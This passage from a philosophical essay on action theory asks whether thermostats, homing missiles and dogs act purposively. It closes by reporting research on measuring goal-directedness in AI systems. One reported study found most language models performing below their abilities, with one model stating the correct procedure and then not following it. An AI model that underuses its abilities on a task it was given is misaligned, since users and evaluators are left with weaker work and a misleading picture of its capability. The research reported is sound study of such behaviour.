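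In the same essay, Davidson discussed a proposal from Armstrong's then unpublished paper "Acting and Trying". Armstrong asked what we must add to "he tried to do it" to get "he did it intentionally". It is not enough to add that his trying brought about the result, as an example from Daniel Bennett shows. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death.

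Armstrong proposed that the chain of causes must at least roughly match the agent's reasoning about how to get what he wants. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, the bullet would hit the victim, and the wound would kill him. Events departed from this plan when the bullet missed, so it is at least doubtful that the gunman killed him intentionally.

Keil points out that hardly anything happens exactly as planned, because plans leave most details open. If a breeze carries the bullet an inch to the left and it still kills the victim, the gunman has killed him intentionally. Yet the gunman thought about neither the breeze nor the pigs. Armstrong can answer that every step of the plan still happens when there is a breeze, whereas the pigs replace the bullet. His proposal will leave some cases unclear, such as a bullet that bounces off a wall before hitting the victim,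 but most people would be unsure about those anyway.

However, the proposal does not help with the climber. The gunman pulled the trigger on purpose before the causal chain went wrong, whereas the climber's chain goes wrong before he has done anything. He may even have reasoned that if he loosened his hold, the other man would fall and he would be rid of the weight, which is what happens. Davidson considered adding that the climber's want and belief must first make him want to loosen his hold. But we can then ask how they caused the new want, and how the new want caused his hands to open. Requiring an intention does not help either, because, as Keil notes, the climber could form the intention to let go and only then lose control of his hands.

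Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, suggests that the immediate cause in such cases is the agent's awareness of what he is contemplating. This fits the climber, who is horrified to find himself thinking of letting go. But a causal theorist cannot rule out every causal chain that includes such awareness, since a man who sets out for the pub because he has noticed that he wants a drink is still acting.

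Armstrong replied to Davidson in *Beliefs and desires as causes of actions* (1975). Keil discusses Armstrong's 1981 answer to the climber case, which compares the mind to a computer. One state of a computer may cause another because its internal processes have become disorganised, rather than through its standard computing practices. People's internal mechanisms can malfunction too. Keil objects that the climber's practical reasoning works properly and that nothing physiologically odd happens in his brain when he takes fright. Armstrong could reply that the fault lies between the reasoning and the hands, but he would still have to say what the mechanism there is supposed to do, since frightened people often lose their grip without anything having broken down.

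Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action. He thought a complete list of conditions would amount to a law that people always act intentionally when those conditions hold. He argued elsewhere that there are no strict laws connecting mental states with physical events. Keil defends this pessimism. But an account of "the right way" could be informative without being a strict law, just as engineers can explain how a bridge carries a load without listing everything that might make it collapse.

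### Guiding a movement while it happens

One repair requires that nothing come between the intention and the first events in the body. This would exclude the climber's fright, but Keil reports John Bishop's objection that the idea of an immediate cause may make no more sense than that of neighbouring points on a line. Even in a normal action, nerve impulses come between the decision and the movement. The fright seems to matter because of how it affects the climber's control of his hands, not because it comes in between.

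Harry Frankfurt took this approach in "The Problem of Action" (1978). In a passage that Stout quotes in *Two ways to understand causality in agency* (2007), Frankfurt argued that whether someone is acting depends on whether his movements are under his guidance as they occur. He thought earlier causes could not settle this, because nothing can guide an event from an earlier time. Guidance in his sense does not require much thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives his example of a spider that controls its legs as it walks across a table.

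Frankfurt's view needs an account of guidance that does not already assume that the agent is acting. According to Keil, Bishop complained that causal theorists who appeal to "guidance" and "control" have brought agency back in without explaining it. Adams and Mele, in *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action* (1989), offer an answer based on cybernetics. On their view, an intention starts a movement and serves as the standard for checking and correcting the agent's progress, while perception provides the information about how the movement is going. This is negative feedback with the intention as the set point. It also explains why a muscle's reflex resistance to being stretched is not something the person does, since the reflex does not correct the muscle's length to match any intention of his.

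The movement of the climber's hands fails this test because his intention, if he had one, had no influence on it once he was unnerved. If the rope had caught on his glove, a man letting go on purpose would have shaken it free, but fright would not have made the climber do so.

Keil describes Mele's treatment of harder versions of the story. In one, the climber intends to let go, and his brain sends signals towards his muscles. The signals never arrive, but they unnerve him and his grip loosens. In another, the signals arrive and his fingers begin to open. Feeling this unnerves him, and he loses his grip from fright. Mele held that the climber does not perform the action of dropping his partner in either case. This seems right, although in the second case he did begin to let go.

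Armstrong had most of this repair available in 1968, when he wrote that perception must act back on the cause of purposive behaviour. Davidson had come close to it in 1963, when he wrote that someone driving a car or swimming the Hellespont constantly takes in information and adjusts what he does. Ten years later, he did not use this point to distinguish the climber from a man who lets go on purpose.

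### Movements too fast to correct

Some actions end before the agent can correct them. A second climber might decide to drop his partner and do so with a quick flick of his fingers. By the time he felt his fingers move, it would be too late to change the movement, but he would still have dropped his partner on purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues allowed for such cases in 1943, when they classed a snake's strike as purposeful but not controlled by feedback.

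Engineers and psychologists call a movement of this kind ballistic because, like a fired shell, it cannot be steered once it has begun. Adams and Mele mention a classic objection that purely ballistic movements are beyond the agent's control. They use it against the philosopher John Searle, whose theory of intention has no place for feedback. The objection is right that the agent cannot control the flick once it has begun, but the flick may still be an action.

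Correction during the movement cannot be what distinguishes the two men. A defender of feedback could say that the flick was the last part of a longer activity that the second climber was guiding, which included holding the rope and watching his partner. But the first climber had been doing these things too, and fright might have opened his hands just as quickly. The difference also cannot be that the second climber would have corrected his aim at the next attempt, as Ryle's marksman does, because there is no next attempt once his partner has fallen.

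A better suggestion is that when someone acts, the details of the movement depend on the details of the intention. If the agent had intended something slightly different, he would have moved in a correspondingly different way. Keil attributes an idea of this kind to Bishop and the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke. If the second climber had intended to open only his left hand, only that hand would have opened. But if the first climber had been thinking of opening only his left hand, fright would probably have loosened both.

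Keil objects that this goes beyond a theory on which one event simply causes another, because it appeals to what would have happened if the agent had intended something else. That may be a problem for Davidson, but Armstrong already said that a purpose is a cause whose effects vary with information. Armstrong can require that a movement depend on the agent's purpose in this detailed way, and treat correction as occurring when there is time for it.

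### A movement that passes through someone else

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a woman who moves her paralysed left arm by pushing it with her right. Her intention guides the left arm throughout, but its movement is only an effect of what she does with the right. Mele suggested that in a genuine action the intention must guide the movement directly, not through another action. Scott Sehon objected that people ordinarily move their arms by contracting their muscles, and on Davidson's view contracting them is itself an action. The woman is clearly acting, so the dispute is about which of her movements is the action.

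A case from Robert Audi, which Stout discusses, raises a more serious difficulty. Tom intends to look at his watch to cut a conversation short. Ann, who likes to think that she makes people do things they would do anyway, presses her buttons. Tom's arm moves when and how he intended, and he notices nothing. Stout holds that Tom is not intentionally looking at his watch.

Suppose Ann would also have made Tom scratch his ear if he had intended to, and that she makes him push back his cuff if it covers his watch. The movement then depends in detail on Tom's intention, and Ann's corrections keep it in line with that intention. So it passes both tests, although Tom doesn't seem to be the one moving his arm.

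The judgement about Tom is less secure than the one about the climber. If a doctor had replaced a damaged nerve in Tom's arm with an electronic relay that passed on every signal in the same way, most people would say that Tom was looking at his watch. Unlike the relay, Ann chooses whether to carry out Tom's intention, and his arm would not move if she got bored and stopped.

Armstrong could therefore add the condition that nobody else's purpose may come between the agent's purpose and the movement. This would not be circular, because his definition of a purpose does not mention action. The condition would exclude Ann and allow the relay, but the idea of feedback does not explain why we need it.

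### Stout: action as a process

Stout thinks that causal theorists keep needing extra conditions because they have the wrong picture of causation. They treat the world as a network of causally linked events and states, with the mind in the middle, affected by the world through perception and affecting it through action. Adding feedback makes the network more complicated, but it still consists of links. Stout prefers a picture from Aristotle that also includes processes. A process occurs when something is manifesting a disposition to produce certain results.

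Stout illustrates the difference with an example about wind and washing. Suppose the wind blows open a window, which hits the button of a tumble dryer with wet washing inside. The wind causes the washing to become dry, but it does not dry the washing. When wind does dry washing, the washing gets drier the longer it hangs there and the harder the wind blows. That process is missing here. To describe what went wrong, we have to say how the wind caused the washing to become dry, not just that it did.

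He defines action in a similar way. Someone brings about a result intentionally if the result is part of the working of a mechanism in him that characteristically produces whatever should happen for that result to come about. If a man posting a letter should walk to the post box, for instance, the mechanism makes him walk there. What he should do depends on some version of practical reason, which may be mistaken. A man who wrongly assumes there is a banana in the kitchen still goes there to eat one. He has tried to eat one even though he finds none, because trying requires only that the mechanism is at work.

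On this account, the first climber is not acting when his hands open, because fright opens them, and fright does not tend to produce whatever would rid him of the weight. The second climber's flick is an action because it is part of the operation of a disposition to do what would achieve his goal. The disposition does not have to correct the flick partway through. Stout says that Tom's movement is part of a mechanism that is sensitive to reasons, but that the mechanism is Ann's.

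Stout only partly explains what it means for a result to belong to a process, or for a mechanism to belong to a person, and his theory depends heavily on both. He admits that until philosophers explain the first, someone may still find counterexamples like the old ones. He regards Tom's case as a challenge rather than an objection, but it raises the same problem for his theory as for the feedback theory. Tom's body is part of Ann's mechanism, but Ann's decision could equally seem to be part of a larger mechanism that starts with Tom. Stout has made it clearer that an account of "the right way" should describe how the result comes about, but he has not completed that account.

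Stout's theory returns to Ryle's account of the clown's tumble by treating an action as the manifestation of a disposition, not as the effect of an earlier mental event. Ryle also distinguished sensible from silly behaviour by its procedure rather than its parentage, and Stout's "how" is a kind of procedure. Stout reads Ryle as rejecting only the view that actions are the last links in causal chains. This fits Place's view that Ryle wrongly assumed that only events can be causes.

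But Stout accepts that the process is causal and that a disposition has an underlying nature that grounds it, both of which Ryle resisted. He also does not require similar behaviour on other occasions. A man's goal of eating a banana may last five minutes and never recur, but his movements during that time can still manifest a disposition to do what the goal requires. Stout can therefore account for a person who boasts from vanity only once.

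These additions bring him close to Armstrong. If a disposition has an underlying nature, Armstrong can say that this nature is the brain state he calls a purpose. The two still disagree about whether a want is a link between what someone sees and what he does, or a way the whole mechanism works. On either view, the climber's want affected his hands without guiding them. This fits Armstrong's view naturally, because a want that could have guided the climber's hands unnerved him instead. Stout can say that a mechanism may have effects that are not part of its working, as a car engine may burn a mechanic's hand.

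## Whether a thermostat or a homing missile acts

A missile's seeker guides its fins all the way to the target, so the missile meets the condition that the frightened climber did not. If a movement is an action whenever an inner state produces and guides it, the missile acts when it turns, and a thermostat acts when it switches on the heating. Anyone who accepts a causal theory of human action but finds this conclusion absurd has to explain what the two devices lack.

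The simplest kind of thermostat contains a strip of two metals, such as brass and steel, fixed face to face. Brass shrinks more than steel as it cools, so the strip bends when the room gets colder. Once it has bent far enough, it touches a contact and completes a circuit that starts the furnace. Turning the dial moves the contact, which changes the temperature at which the furnace starts.

### What makes a cause mental

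Purposive activity could be simply feedback, a more complicated sort of feedback, or feedback with a mental cause. Armstrong's definition of a purpose as an "information-sensitive mental cause" suggests the third view. On that view, even a missile that steers well is not flying purposively if nothing in it is mental.

This helps only if we can tell whether a cause is mental without first knowing whether the behaviour is purposive. Armstrong's general definition of a mental state mentions only "a certain sort of behaviour". If he meant purposive behaviour, the definition is circular, because the missile's flight is purposive only if its cause is mental, and the cause is mental only if the flight is purposive. If he meant any behaviour, the state of the missile's guidance system counts as mental. The words "of the person" in the definition would exclude the missile, but they would also exclude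 dogs, and Armstrong thought that animals probably have some awareness of their own minds.

Defining beliefs and purposes together, as Lewis proposed, avoids the circularity. But the short description of the walker also fits a missile almost exactly. Heat from the aircraft changes the state of the missile's seeker, the guidance system keeps the fins working, and the seeker's state determines which way the fins turn. To exclude the missile, Armstrong would have to lengthen the description, for example by requiring the state that registers the target to work together with several different purposes.

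Each addition would describe a further connection between inner states. So "mental" in Armstrong's definition means having enough connections of the right kind, and the view that purposive activity needs a mental cause becomes the view that it needs more complicated feedback. Armstrong can hardly object, since his analysis leaves open what mental states are made of.

Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, avoids the circle by reversing the order of explanation. He argues that causal theorists have no independent way of attributing intentions, because what a person intends depends on how he would behave in an indefinite number of situations. He concludes that we should work out which activity is purposeful before we attribute intentions. On his view, an action results from a process that adapts its results to whatever it would be rational to do, and an agent is "essentially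 a teleological machine".

Stout therefore cannot dismiss the missile just for being a machine, but he can ask how far its behaviour adapts. If the target's pilot releases a flare, a simple heat-seeking missile may follow it instead of the aircraft. The missile's turns depend on where the heat is, so they are the turns needed to hit the aircraft only while the engine is the hottest thing in view. But a greyhound that follows a mechanical hare round a track is still chasing something, so being easy to fool doesn't show that an animal or a device has no purpose.

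### Guidance, and goals that are missing

Two of the conditions philosophers have proposed do not distinguish the devices from a dog, because all three meet them. Armstrong requires an inner state that keeps the behaviour going. The thermostat's contact stays where the householder put it, the missile's guidance system keeps working until impact, and a dog's hunger keeps it searching the kitchen. Armstrong also requires that information correct the behaviour, a kind of correction that Rosenblueth and colleagues made the mark of teleological behaviour. All three correct their behaviour in this way, although the thermostat can only switch the furnace on or off.

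Scheffler's example of a man searching for a key that has melted suggests another condition, that something in the system must specify the goal even when the goal does not exist. Powers thought a reference signal did this. A dog seems to meet the condition when it digs for a bone that somebody has taken away. The thermostat meets it minimally, because the position of its contact sets 20 degrees as the stopping point even in a house that has never been that warm.

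A simple homing missile is worse than a thermostat at representing an absent goal. Its set point is an angle of zero between its heading and whatever heat source the seeker has found, and nothing in it specifies an aircraft. If the heat disappears, the missile has nothing to steer by. This is awkward for the view that real purpose begins with representing an absent goal, since most people would find the missile more purposeful than the thermostat.

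### McCarthy's three beliefs

John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ascribed beliefs to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) considered a thermostat that allows a margin of one degree. In his account, when the dial is at 20, the thermostat believes the room is too cold if the temperature is below 19 degrees, too hot if it is above 21, and all right in between. Its only goal is for the room to be all right. He ascribed no other beliefs to it.

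McCarthy held that ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that engineers can understand a thermostat perfectly well without mentioning beliefs, but he chose it as an example because such a simple case makes clear what ascribing a belief involves.

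He used his own heating system as an example. When it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The cause was a stuck valve, and neither thermostat was mistaken. The language of belief at least distinguished a false reading from a correct command that had no effect, which a plumber needs to do.

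McCarthy then imagined a better system, which would detect that its commands had failed and do something else. It would have information about its own state as well as the state of the house, which is roughly what Armstrong thought purposive thinking requires. But this would not be enough to make it conscious. Stoljar worries that a system could be sensitive to its own states at a "sub-personal level", meaning in its internal workings, while the system as a whole had no awareness.

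The American philosopher John Searle thought the claim that thermostats have beliefs was ridiculous. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and being told the three. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that any theory that denies this is refuted. He also asked what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have beliefs that could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious.

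Searle's appeal to the starting fact that thermostats have no beliefs is not convincing, because ordinary judgement about thermostats is too insecure to refute a theory by itself. His list of the ways in which people believe things is more useful. McCarthy's thermostat cannot half believe that the room is cold, since the strip either touches the contact or does not. Ramsey's theory holds that people act on different degrees of confidence, and the thermostat has no such degrees to measure. A dog that hesitates where two trails divide is a better candidate for having them, though few people would call a dog dogmatic. The list as a whole describes adult human beliefs, and a creature could have beliefs without having every kind on it.

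### Readings with only one use

If belief has no typical effect on behaviour, as Geach's cases suggest, we need another way to describe what it contributes to behaviour. Godfrey-Smith suggests that a belief might be a function from contexts to dispositions to behave, where each context includes much of the rest of the person's psychology. Given what else a person wants and believes, the function specifies what the belief would dispose them to do.

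Even a thermostat has a very small function of this kind. When the strip's bend corresponds to 18 degrees, the furnace comes on if the dial is at 20 and stays off if the dial is at 15. The same reading therefore has different effects in different contexts, but the contexts differ only in the temperature that somebody has chosen. The thermostat could not use the reading for another purpose, such as determining whether the plants should be brought in.

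The British philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1981 that a belief must be able to serve many different projects. He contrasted a man who believes that a substance is poisonous with a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat ill. The rat can show its supposed belief only by not eating the food, whereas the man can act on his by keeping the substance away from his children, giving it to an enemy, or taking it himself if he wants to die.

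The missile fails Evans's test because its reading of the engine's position can only turn it towards the engine. A pilot who sees the same engine may chase it, avoid it or report it. Armstrong compared a perception to a key that its owner may leave unused, but the missile cannot detect the engine without turning towards it.

Unlike Evans's rat, a dog can use the same piece of knowledge for several projects. If it knows where the pond is, it may go there to drink, to cool down or to find a stick. Its knowledge still serves far fewer projects than a person's would, and nothing suggests a particular number of projects that a reading must serve to count as a belief.

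### Dennett's improved thermostat

In his 1965 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Mind and the Brain*, Dennett thanked Ryle for his advice and encouragement at every step. Dennett held that no mental capacity is beyond a machine, though he did not think the point was worth much. He also rejected strict behaviourism, comparing it to a physics that reduced brittleness to statements about what would break and refused to consider changes in a crystal's structure.

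Dennett later distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature, for example to calculate how far a strip of brass and steel will bend. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as its makers intended, so we predict that a thermostat set to 20 will start the furnace when the room is at 17. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

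In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett held that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour this last method predicts reliably in many different circumstances. We could say that a lectern stays put because it wants to, but that doesn't help us predict its behaviour, since we already expected it to stay put. The method suits the missile much better, because a pilot who releases a flare may well be asking himself what the missile will take for an engine.

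Dennett admitted that a simple thermostat has no concept of heat. The same control mechanism, attached to a float and a tap, would regulate the water level in a tank just as well. So at most we could say the thermostat believes that something is too F and that doing K will make it less F, but nothing shows that F is coldness.

Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat step by step. Its makers give it an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. They give it enough geography to work out that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. They also give it more to do, such as buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the draught-proofing. With each step, fewer other jobs would suit the device. Its states would no longer make sense if it were attached to a water tank, since shivering people and Canadian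 winters have nothing to do with the water level. Eventually the only reasonable interpretation is that its states are about heat and about this house, though Dennett thought there was no particular moment at which this became true.

The example makes it plausible that a state can gradually come to be about heat through its connections with other states and with the world. It also gives a reason to require that beliefs serve many goals. A state with one cause and one effect could be about almost anything that fits the same pattern, but each new use of the state rules out some of the alternatives.

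*The physical mandate for belief-goal psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) gives a related argument for describing certain physical systems by states that resemble beliefs and goals. It argues that we can legitimately predict some events from assumptions about later ones, but that such explanations also need something like fallible beliefs. For example, someone who assumes that the missile will hit the aircraft can work backwards to the turns it must make. This method fails once a flare is burning, unless the observer adds that the missile has mistaken the flare for the engine.

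Dennett argued that the patterns the intentional stance finds are real, in reply to the objection that the stance shows only how we find it convenient to talk. A physicist who could predict the motion of every particle when someone orders shares would still miss what all the different ways of placing that order have in common. This is a good reply, but we may not be able to tell from the pattern what produced it. Someone who agrees with Armstrong will want to know which state of the missile turned the fins, and can use the stance only as evidence of where to look.

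### Who wired the strip to the furnace

The American philosopher Fred Dretske offered a different test in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He accepted that the bend in the strip means that the room has a certain temperature, in the way that tree rings mean that a tree has a certain age. But something that has a meaning can have effects that are not due to that meaning. If a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word on a high note, the glass would have shattered even if the word had meant nothing.

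Dretske distinguished the cause that triggers a process from the cause that structures it. A fall in temperature triggers the process in which the thermostat's strip bends and the furnace starts. The structuring cause explains why the bend starts a furnace rather than a garden sprinkler. An electrician wired the strip to the furnace, and he used that strip because its bend indicates the temperature. So the meaning of the bend helps explain what the thermostat does, but only because the electrician knew that meaning and had a purpose of his own.

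Suppose a puppy sees its owner pick up the lead. At first this means nothing to it, but a walk follows each time the puppy runs to the door, and soon the sight of the lead makes it run there. A brain state now causes the running, partly because that state indicated the lead on past occasions when running was followed by a walk. The puppy acquired this connection between the state and its movements by learning, without anyone building it in. Dretske held that in learning of this kind, what an inner state indicates comes to explain the animal's behaviour, and the state becomes a belief.

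Ryle had also made readiness to learn a mark of intelligence, and an ordinary thermostat or missile fails by either standard. But Dretske's requirement also excludes some animal behaviour. A moth that dives when it hears a bat does so because its ancestors survived by diving, not because of anything the moth has learnt. Dretske accepted that beliefs do not explain its behaviour. He would have to say much the same of a newly hatched turtle crawling to the sea.

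The requirement also gives odd results about copies. Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of himself. A puppy duplicated this way would run to the door at the sight of the lead, but it would have no past to explain why. On Dretske's theory it would have no beliefs yet, whereas on Armstrong's it would want a walk at once, because it would be in the same states as the original. It seems better to use a puppy's history to explain how it came to have its wants and beliefs, and its present states to explain why it runs.

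Some modern thermostats do learn. If the householder turns the dial up at six every morning, the device begins to raise the temperature at that time by itself. Dretske could say that engineers decided what would count as a correction. But the puppy didn't choose what counts as a reward either, since natural selection determined that. The real difference seems to be whether the rewards serve the learner or somebody else.

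### Borrowed goals

Searle called our tools extensions of our purposes, which is why we can say that an automatic door "knows" when to open without meaning it literally. On this view, the thermostat's goal belongs to the householder. The earlier example of a weapon that hunts people its designer wanted to spare shows that a machine's goal can differ from what its designer wants, but not that the goal is the machine's own.

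Where a goal came from doesn't determine whose goal it is. A soldier may take a hill because an officer ordered him to, and a man may want a certain beer because of an advertisement, but the goals are still theirs. A police dog that searches luggage for drugs pursues its handler's goal for the sake of its own. The handler wants the drugs, while the dog usually wants the toy it gets for finding them and would probably lose interest in luggage if the toys stopped coming.

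This suggests that a goal is a system's own if the system pursues it for its own sake, or for the sake of something else that it pursues. The thermostat is a problem for this suggestion. It doesn't keep the room at 20 degrees for the sake of anything else, so its goal would count as its own simply because it has no others. Jonas and Nahas can avoid this result by tying a system's goals to its needs or its way of life. Someone who rejects their view could instead require that the system be able to give up the goal when it conflicts with another. The soldier can refuse to take the hill, and a hungry dog may leave its bowl when a larger dog arrives, but the thermostat has only one goal and can't give it up.

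The table shows how a bimetal thermostat, a simple heat-seeking missile and a dog compare.

| Condition | Who proposes or relies on it | Thermostat | Missile | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inner state keeps the behaviour going | Armstrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information corrects the behaviour | Rosenblueth and colleagues, Armstrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Something specifies the goal even when it is absent | Powers | Minimally, by the position of the contact | No | Yes |
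| Beliefs can serve many goals | Evans | No | No | Yes, within limits |
| The system learns from its own results | Ryle, Dretske | No | No | Yes |
| The goal is the system's own | Jonas, Nahas | No | No | Yes |

### Steps without a single line

The British philosopher Aaron Sloman thought that people wasted effort arguing about where to draw the line. In "The Mind as a Control System" (1993), he distinguished a belief-like part of a thermostat's state from a desire-like part. The belief-like part is the bend in the strip, which changes with the room's temperature. The desire-like part is the position of the contact, which does not change with the room but helps determine how the thermostat will change it. Sloman was less interested in whether these should be called "belief" and "desire" than in what becomes possible as designers add parts.

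A system with two goals that can conflict needs a way to choose between them. One that stores information for later needs a way to find it at the right moment, and one that can acquire new goals needs something to produce them. Sloman held that many separate steps divide the possible designs, rather than a single large gap or a continuous range. Adding a second goal is one such step, because a system cannot have half a goal.

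In some respects the missile is closer to acting than the thermostat is. The motor that holds a fin at the angle set by the guidance system is a feedback loop controlled by another feedback loop, much as a man's reflexes steady his muscles while he reaches for a glass. But unlike the dog at its bowl, the missile does not have to weigh hitting the aircraft against anything else.

Stuart (1993), in *When is it Justifiable to Ascribe Mental States to Non-Human Systems?*, agrees that a system's architecture affects which mental capacities it could have. But she argues that the inner workings of machines can be ranked by complexity while those of minds cannot, and that subjectivity and awareness matter more than whether a system's states are about anything. If she is right, no number of Sloman's steps would be enough without awareness. Armstrong's driver on the monotonous road makes it hard to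 require awareness for each action, since he steers for miles without being conscious of driving. She could still require that an agent be capable of awareness, which would be a difference of kind. But that requirement would need its own defence, because the explanation of the driver's steering does not seem to depend on his being capable of awareness.

Jonas's appeal to need also gives a difference of kind between every organism and every present machine. Dretske's appeal to learning instead groups the moth with the thermostat. Someone who accepts neither premise and, like Armstrong, defines mental states by what they do is left with differences of degree or with Sloman's steps. On this view, the missile's flight is purposive in a minimal sense, because an inner state directs it and information corrects it. That does not show that the missile is an agent performing an action. We say that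 the man acts, and not just that his desire for a drink moves his legs, because he has other desires and beliefs that could have kept him at home, while the missile has nothing comparable that could override its steering.

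## What would show that an AI system has goals

The makers of a modern AI system usually can't say what each part of it does, as the engineers who design a missile can. They train a neural network, a large collection of simple calculating units, by adjusting the connections between the units until the network's outputs improve. Nobody writes in a set point that an inspector could look up. So even after deciding what a purpose is, we need evidence that a particular system has one.

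Researchers look for two kinds of evidence that an AI system has goals. The first is how the system's behaviour changes with its circumstances. Ryle relied on this kind of evidence when he judged a marksman by how he allowed for the wind. The second is a state inside the system that steers its behaviour, which is what Armstrong took a purpose to be.

### Changing the effects of an action

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count something as an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. A policy is a rule that links situations to actions. A firm sets its price to make a profit, and would set a different one if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

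The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it heads three times in four and slides the opposite way otherwise. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it heads left, its chance is 0.30. If the experimenters then change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, heading left becomes the better choice, with a chance of 0.70, because the mouse will usually end up on the right. If the mouse learns this over repeated trials and starts heading left, its choice depends on the consequences of that choice.

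The method can also separate ends from means. The mouse adapts to the ice only because its position affects whether it eats. If the experimenters cut this connection, for example by handing out cheese at random, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice.

Kenton and colleagues apply the criterion to a thermostat by imagining that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. So the thermostat is not an agent by their definition, although it passes Powers's test, in which the investigator disturbs the temperature but leaves the heater alone. But designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

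They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. After training, engineers usually freeze the network's connections, so unless they retrain it, it keeps behaving the same way even if its actions start to have new effects. Dretske had similarly traced the thermostat's usefulness to the electrician who wired it.

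The criterion requires that the system be able to find out about the change. A driver whose steering wheel suddenly worked in reverse would probably crash, but he could adapt if someone warned him. This makes the verdict on frozen networks less clear for language models, which are networks trained to predict text. If a user tells such a model that a command that used to save a file now deletes it, the model may well use a different command, even though its connections have not changed. By this criterion, that would be evidence of agency in the model itself and not only in its training.

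### A score for the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the score is

MEG = average of [log *p* − log(1/*n*)].

Here *n* is the number of available actions, and *p* is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker gives to the action the system took. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", where entropy is a measure of randomness. For each level of success, the researchers model the most random behaviour that would achieve it, to assume as little as possible beyond the goal. They use whichever model predicts the system best. If the system makes several decisions, they add up the scores.

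Suppose a mouse can go left or right, sees where the cheese is, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the average of log *p* is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, which is −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can score such behaviour as negative.

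Researchers tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid to a goal square without falling off a cliff. The agent's score fell as they made its moves more random. Its score for the intended goal also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved as well as possible. This makes sense if the score measures evidence of a goal, since reaching a target that is hard to miss is only weak evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

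A thermostat that always turns the furnace on when the room is cold and off when it is warm would also score 0.69, so this measure disagrees with the criterion in *Discovering Agents*. The marble in the bowl seems to do equally well if we treat the direction it rolls as its decision and the bottom of the bowl as its goal. The measure therefore has the same difficulty that Nagel faced. It measures how well a goal predicts something's behaviour, but we must already know that the thing is a candidate for having goals.

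The result also depends on which outcomes the investigator considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its "goal" is defined as performing those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model by the text it produces would not be very informative. But if the investigator overlooks the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. They suggest that looking inside a network might eventually avoid both problems.

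### Whether a language model does its best

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result).

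Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres. Given how well the model measures, it could average 17, but it actually averages 16.5. It gains 1.5 of the 2 centimetres possible over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures poorly could still score 1 by making full use of its limited skill.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. In one task, the model had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them. In another, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the program sometimes replaced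 its action with a random one or interrupted with a passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all these demands. The researchers also gave each model the parts of each task separately to estimate what it could do.

Most of the models performed below their abilities. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each block once and moved on. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't bring the models up to their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

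Ryle would probably have called Gemini careless, since it could state the right procedure and had shown elsewhere that it could follow it. But combining several skills may be a further skill that some models lacked. Everitt and colleagues reply that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach the larger tasks, and that longer exchanges did not explain the decline. They also admit that they measured only how far the models pursued the goal they were given. A company may have trained its model to finish quickly, so the model that took one measurement could have been pursuing a different goal well. The tests date from March and April 2025, and the company's later models may behave quite differently.

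### Plans in a network that solves puzzles

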